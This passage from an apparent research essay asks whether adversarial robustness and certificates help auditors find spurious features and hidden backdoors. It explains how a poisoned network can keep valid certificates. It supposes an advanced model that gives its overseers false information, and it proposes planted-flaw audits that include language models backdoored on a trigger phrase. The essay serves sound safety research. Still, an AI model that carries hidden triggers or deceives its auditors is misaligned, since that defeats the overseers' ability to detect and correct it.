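So the effect depends on the norm and the data. This complicates the evidence on perception, because Gaziv and colleagues trained their networks with ℓ2 budgets and found that ℓ∞ training gave significantly weaker control over what people saw. ℓ2 training produced the clearest pictures for people, but it is also the type that favours spurious features in the linear model. Deep networks may not behave the same way, though an auditor has reason to check whether they do.

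Moayeri and colleagues also found that spurious correlations can improve adversarial robustness, as long as they hold in the test data. Part of a network's high robust accuracy could therefore come from something like the stamp, and the accuracy would stay high until the network was tested on X-rays from another hospital.

### What a certificate tells an auditor

A certificate rules out some reasons for a prediction. If a proof shows that no ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255 can alter an X-ray's label, the label can't depend entirely on a pattern that such a change could reverse. The pattern may still contribute to the prediction. For example, if it accounts for 0.3 of a score of 1.0, reversing it lowers the score to 0.4, and the label stays the same.

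A certificate doesn't show whether the remaining reasons for a prediction are good or bad. Suppose the shape of a lung and the stamp in the corner of the X-ray each have a value of +1 when a patient is ill, and no allowed change can shift either by more than 0.1. A classifier that uses only the shape and one that uses only the stamp would both have a worst-case score of 0.9. They receive identical certificates on every X-ray where the two features agree.

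An auditor who suspects that the model relies on the stamp can ask for a different proof, one showing that the label stays the same when every pixel in that corner can take any value from 0 to 1 and the rest of the X-ray is fixed. Such a proof would establish that nothing in the corner, including the stamp, can change the label on that X-ray. A counterexample would show that some pattern there can change it, although the pattern might be one that no hospital prints. This kind of certificate gives some information about what the model's label depends on, but the auditor has to know which part of the image to test.

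Adding a hidden trigger usually moves an image far outside its certified region. A patch of 30 × 30 pixels covers 2,700 colour intensities, and changing each by 0.4 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 21. Certificates from randomized smoothing mostly cover radii of 3 or less. A poisoned network could therefore have a valid certificate on every clean test image.

### The safety argument and its difficulties

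*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker et al., 2022), a survey of methods for studying what happens inside neural networks, argues that interpretability is closely linked to research on adversarial robustness. It cites evidence that robust networks are easier to interpret and that training networks to have clearer explanations makes them more robust. Interpretability tools can help people design attacks, which is a good test of the tools, and adversarial examples can reveal what a network has learned.

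The argument matters for safety because a test set covers only the failures that somebody thought to include. A model might behave badly only on rare inputs, and an advanced one might give its overseers false information even when it has the correct information. To find such failures, auditors can search for inputs that trigger them or look inside the model for the computation that causes them. Readable adversarial examples would help with both, because an auditor who recognises what caused one failure can predict others. This is hard to do when the example is a pattern that looks like static.

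The survey warns that interpretability methods produce hypotheses, which researchers too often treat as conclusions. A clear picture of a striped pattern suggests that a unit detects stripes, but someone still has to test that on new images. Auditors who see clearer pictures could even become overconfident if they stop checking sooner.

Robustness and readability may also have a common cause. Adversarial training is a form of regularisation, and perhaps any method that keeps a network from reacting to irrelevant detail would make it both more robust and easier to read. But the methods do not seem interchangeable, since the two modified AlexNets were equally robust but differed greatly in how recognisable their metamers were. If readability is the goal, training for it directly may be better than relying on robustness.

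Robust training that lowers ImageNet accuracy by 20 points would certainly make a system less competitive, and Räuker and colleagues warn that developers may not adopt safer methods that do this. An auditor could instead train a robust copy of the system in use and study that, but the copy may have learned different features. Smoothing the original network, as Sun and colleagues did, reduces this problem.

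The most serious problem with this argument is that the failures it is meant to address have little to do with small perturbations. A model that misbehaves when its input contains a certain phrase or object is responding to something large and visible. Training it to ignore changes of 8/255 gives us no particular reason to expect that response to disappear or become easier to find. The backdoor experiments offer some hope, but the auditors in them used perturbation budgets of 20 to 60, far larger than any certificate covers.

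Räuker and colleagues recommend testing interpretability methods by planting flaws in models and counting how often people find them. None of the experiments above tested robust training this way. Researchers could do so by planting the same flaw in ordinary and robust networks and giving them to auditors who didn't know which was which. If auditors found the flaw in 50% of ordinary networks and 70% of robust ones, researchers would need about 93 audits of each kind of network to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

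### Language models

All these experiments used models of images or sounds. Studies of adversarial training in language models, such as those by Xhonneux and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues, measured how often attacks succeeded and how useful the models remained, but not whether people understood the models better. That question appears to be untested.

The results for images may not carry over to language models. People can look at a perturbed photograph, but a perturbed embedding or activation usually doesn't correspond to any text. Adversarial training for chat models also has a narrower purpose, mainly to teach them to refuse harmful requests, and may leave most of what they compute unchanged.

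The planted-flaw test would work for language models too. Researchers could train several copies of a model to give wrong answers whenever a certain phrase appears, apply latent adversarial training to half of them, and ask auditors to find the phrase. Before the audit, they would have to check that the phrase still triggered wrong answers after the extra training, because Sheshadri and colleagues designed their method to remove hidden behaviour of this sort.
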